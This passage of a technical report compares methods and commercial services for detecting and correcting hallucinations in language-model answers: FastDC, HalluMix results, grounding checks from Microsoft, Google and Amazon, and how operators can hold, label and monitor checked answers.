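A measures the model's uncertainty about its original answer, and each d is the distance in meaning between that answer and one of the others, from 0 to 2. Suppose A is 0.5 and the first six distances add up to 2. Even if the other four are all 0, the score will be 0.1, above the threshold of 0.083 for short answers, so FastDC can send the answer to correction and cancel the other four.

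Correction usually leaves most of the old text in place. A model normally writes the corrected version one token at a time. FastDC proposes several tokens from the old answer at once, and the model accepts them up to the first one it would not have generated itself. In the FastDC paper's example, the old answer says a museum in Rome opened in 1997, but the evidence gives 1998. The model accepts "in", writes 1998 instead of 1997, and later takes "central Rome" from the old answer.

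The researchers ran 256 questions through a model with 14 billion parameters on one graphics processor, with up to 32 questions in progress at a time:

| | One-sentence answers, before | With FastDC | Paragraph answers, before | With FastDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per second | 2.44 | 3.78 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Average wait | 11.4 s | 7.5 s | 46.6 s | 38.0 s |
| Slowest 5% waited more than | 53.9 s | 28.9 s | 100.8 s | 72.5 s |

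FastDC therefore handled 1.55 times as many short answers per second and 1.22 times as many long ones. Reusing text initially cut the rate for long answers by 16%, because testing several proposed tokens at once interfered with the ordinary writing on the same processor. Separating the two kinds of work in one part of the model more than made up for this loss.

The researchers tested whether FastDC reduced quality by comparing its outputs with the ordinary system's. With settings that keep the arithmetic the same from run to run, both systems made the same decisions and returned the same text. With normal settings, 24% of FastDC's long answers matched the ordinary system's word for word, but the ordinary system matched its own earlier output about as rarely. They did not score the answers for accuracy, so it is unclear whether the check itself improved them.

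### Checking less

FastDC's first stage is also a way to save work, since only doubtful answers go on to the expensive search and correction. In the timing runs, 14.4% of the short answers and 55.5% of the long ones did so. If q is the share that goes on, screening saves money only when:

cost of screening < (1 − q) × cost of a full check

Screening is therefore worthwhile if it uses up to 86% of the resources of a full check for a short answer, or up to 45% for a long one. Writing ten extra paragraphs may well use more than 45%. Screening by uncertainty also misses errors that the model repeats with confidence, and the FastDC tests did not measure how many.

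A service can also reduce work by judging many claims in one call, much as SERC does by running one search per sentence. *HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on accuracy from a test of seven detectors on 6,500 examples. On summaries of medical papers, Lynx, a model that reads the whole summary at once, was right 91% of the time, compared with 58% for a version of MiniCheck that judges one sentence at a time. On one set of short sentence pairs, MiniCheck was right 88% of the time and Lynx 70%.

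The result for summaries probably overstates how well the single call works. The unsupported summaries were real ones paired with unrelated documents, so a detector only had to notice that the subject was different. A summary paired with its own document but containing one wrong date would be a harder test.

### What the main services offer

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell checks that compare an answer with material the customer supplies, so the customer still has to find the right documents. The details below are from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* and *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, and Amazon Web Services' *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* and *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*.

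| Service | Takes in | Returns | Does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft groundedness detection | 7,500 characters of text and 55,000 of sources | A verdict, with explanations in a slower mode; corrected text if requested | Languages other than English, officially |
| Google check grounding | About 4,000 words and up to 200 source texts of 10,000 characters | An overall score, and citations for each sentence | Correction; errors within part of a sentence |
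| Amazon contextual grounding | 5,000 characters of answer, 1,000 of question and 100,000 of sources | One score for support and one for relevance; can block the answer | Correction; the location of an error |
| Amazon Automated Reasoning | An answer, and rules from a document of up to 50,000 characters | One of seven findings, with the relevant rules | Statements outside the rules; languages other than English |

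Microsoft's correction feature has been in preview since September 2024, when *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024) announced it on a company blog. An example in Microsoft's documentation shows a risk. A customer asks for the current interest rate, the draft answer is 5%, and the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The service changes the answer to 4.5% but leaves out the date, so a reader in 2026 would mistake an old rate for the current one. According to The Decoder, Microsoft cautions that correction brings text closer to its sources but does not guarantee accuracy.

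Google's check treats each sentence as one claim. In Google's example about *Titanic*, the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" receives no citation, although half of it is right. Google says the check responds in under half a second.

Amazon's grounding check has two tiers. The older one, Classic, lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. The Standard tier allows for such inferences and phrases.

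Turbo360 lists the price of Microsoft's check as $0.38 per 1,000 records of up to 1,000 characters each. At that rate, checking a 3,000-character answer costs about a tenth of a cent, though the source text may add to the cost.

### Amazon's 99% figure

Unlike the other checks, Automated Reasoning uses formal logic. A language model first turns a document of rules into logic, which the customer can review and correct. Several models then translate each answer into the same logic, and a solver (a program that determines what follows from a set of statements) compares the translation with the rules.

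An, Bayless and colleagues illustrate this with a park's admission fees in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A senior has $35.40 to spend in the low season, and a chatbot answers that this is not enough. The price is $35.75 with the ordinary senior discount, but visitors can also buy credits at a discount, and $15 of credits lowers the total to $35.34. The service therefore returns "satisfiable", meaning that the answer holds under some conditions but not others. Two Claude models from 2025 had accepted the answer as correct.

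AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% figure. These are the seller's own numbers. The research paper, also by Amazon staff, reports 99.4% for something narrower, which it calls soundness:

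soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all decisions)

A service that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. In the test, Amazon's service approved only 169 of 1,131 correct answers and 10 of 558 incorrect ones, so its ordinary accuracy was 42.4%. If every answer it did not approve counts as flagged, its recall for incorrect answers was 98% and its precision 36%. These rates may suit a benefits office that can pass unapproved answers to staff, but they would be a poor basis for automatic deletion.

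### Tests by outsiders

Independent evidence on these services is thin. Emery and colleagues tested Microsoft's and Google's checks on HalluMix in 2025:

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 78.4% | 78.1% | 79.5% |
| Google | 72.7% | 66.8% | 91.5% |

Half of the examples were unsupported. If only 5% of a service's answers were unsupported and the same error rates held, about 16% of Microsoft's flags and 10% of Google's would be correct. Microsoft's measured accuracy may also be too high, because its service could not process 304 of the longest examples.

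Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* also tests Amazon's grounding check, on 483 answers to questions from healthcare professionals. Amazon's check judged 62.3% of the answers correctly, the best result among six tools that included Microsoft's and Google's; the worst scored 53.6%. The tools did little better than flagging no answers, which would have scored about 55%.

Both tests come from companies that sell a competing detector, and each company's own product came first in its test. Blue Guardrails reports 94.4% for its product on a test it designed. Neither company tested Microsoft's corrections, so how often those corrections introduce errors remains unknown.

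### Holding an answer or correcting it later

An operator can hold each answer until the check is complete, or show it immediately and correct it later. Holding is safer, since a reader may act on a wrong dose or price before the correction appears. The half-second delay with Google's check would hardly be noticeable, but FastDC takes an average of 38 seconds to check a chatbot's paragraph, and few people would wait that long.

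The services also limit the choice. Automated Reasoning accepts only complete answers. Amazon's grounding check works with streaming, in which text appears as the model writes it, but the reader may see a whole answer before the check marks it as irrelevant. One compromise is to label the text as unchecked until the check finishes and then mark any changes, so that a reader who has already copied the first version can see what was wrong.

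The number of rewrites also needs a limit. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends stopping after two to five rounds and showing either the best version with a warning or a standard message. Sometimes asking the user a question works better than another rewrite. In the park example, the chatbot could ask whether the visitor is willing to buy credits.

Showing readers the results of a check can mislead them as well as help them. Citations beside each sentence could make a wrong answer look right, as the highlights in the *HoT* experiment did. A warning based on Amazon's single score for a whole answer may have little effect, just as the confidence labels that Warren and colleagues tested had little effect.

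Text without a citation or warning is hard to interpret. Google's check gives no citation to "Here is what I found", which needs none, or to the sentence about Brad Pitt, which is partly false. The two would look the same in a chatbot that displayed only citations. Readers may also assume that text without a warning is supported, but Microsoft's check missed about a fifth of the unsupported examples in HalluMix. Separate labels for "supported", "not supported" and "not checked" would avoid some of this confusion.

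### What to log and watch

AWS advises customers to log the question and answer, the finding and the rules behind it, every rewrite, the action taken, and the version of the policy. With the equivalent records for any checker, an operator can follow these figures from week to week:

| Figure | How to calculate it | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Answers checked ÷ answers that needed checking | A fall suggests a faulty setting or timeouts |
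| Flag rate | Flagged claims ÷ claims checked | The writing model, the questions or the verifier changed |
| Edit rate | Edited answers ÷ answers checked | A rise puts more correct text at risk |
| Text removed | Characters deleted ÷ characters in the drafts | A rise may mean that answers are losing useful content |
| Complaints | Confirmed reports of correct text changed ÷ edited answers | A rise suggests more false alarms or worse repairs |

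Coverage is the first concern because a check can fail without an error message. If a developer forgets to tag the text for Automated Reasoning, the request succeeds but the check never runs, and the only sign is a usage count of zero. J C (2025) reported a similar problem with a preview version of Microsoft's service in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*. The verdict changed when a text grew from 750 to 751 characters, although the documented limit was 7,500.

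A fall in the flag rate from 6% to 2% could mean that a new model makes fewer errors or that the checker has stopped catching them. Running a fixed set of answers with known errors through the checker every day helps distinguish the two. A sudden rise may also come from a change in settings. If a customer on Amazon's Standard tier updates the configuration without naming the tier, the service returns to Classic, which can score the same answer differently.

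Complaints reveal only part of the damage done when the checker changes correct sentences, because most readers never see the draft. A link to the original wording would let them report such changes, and a regular hand audit can find some that nobody reports.
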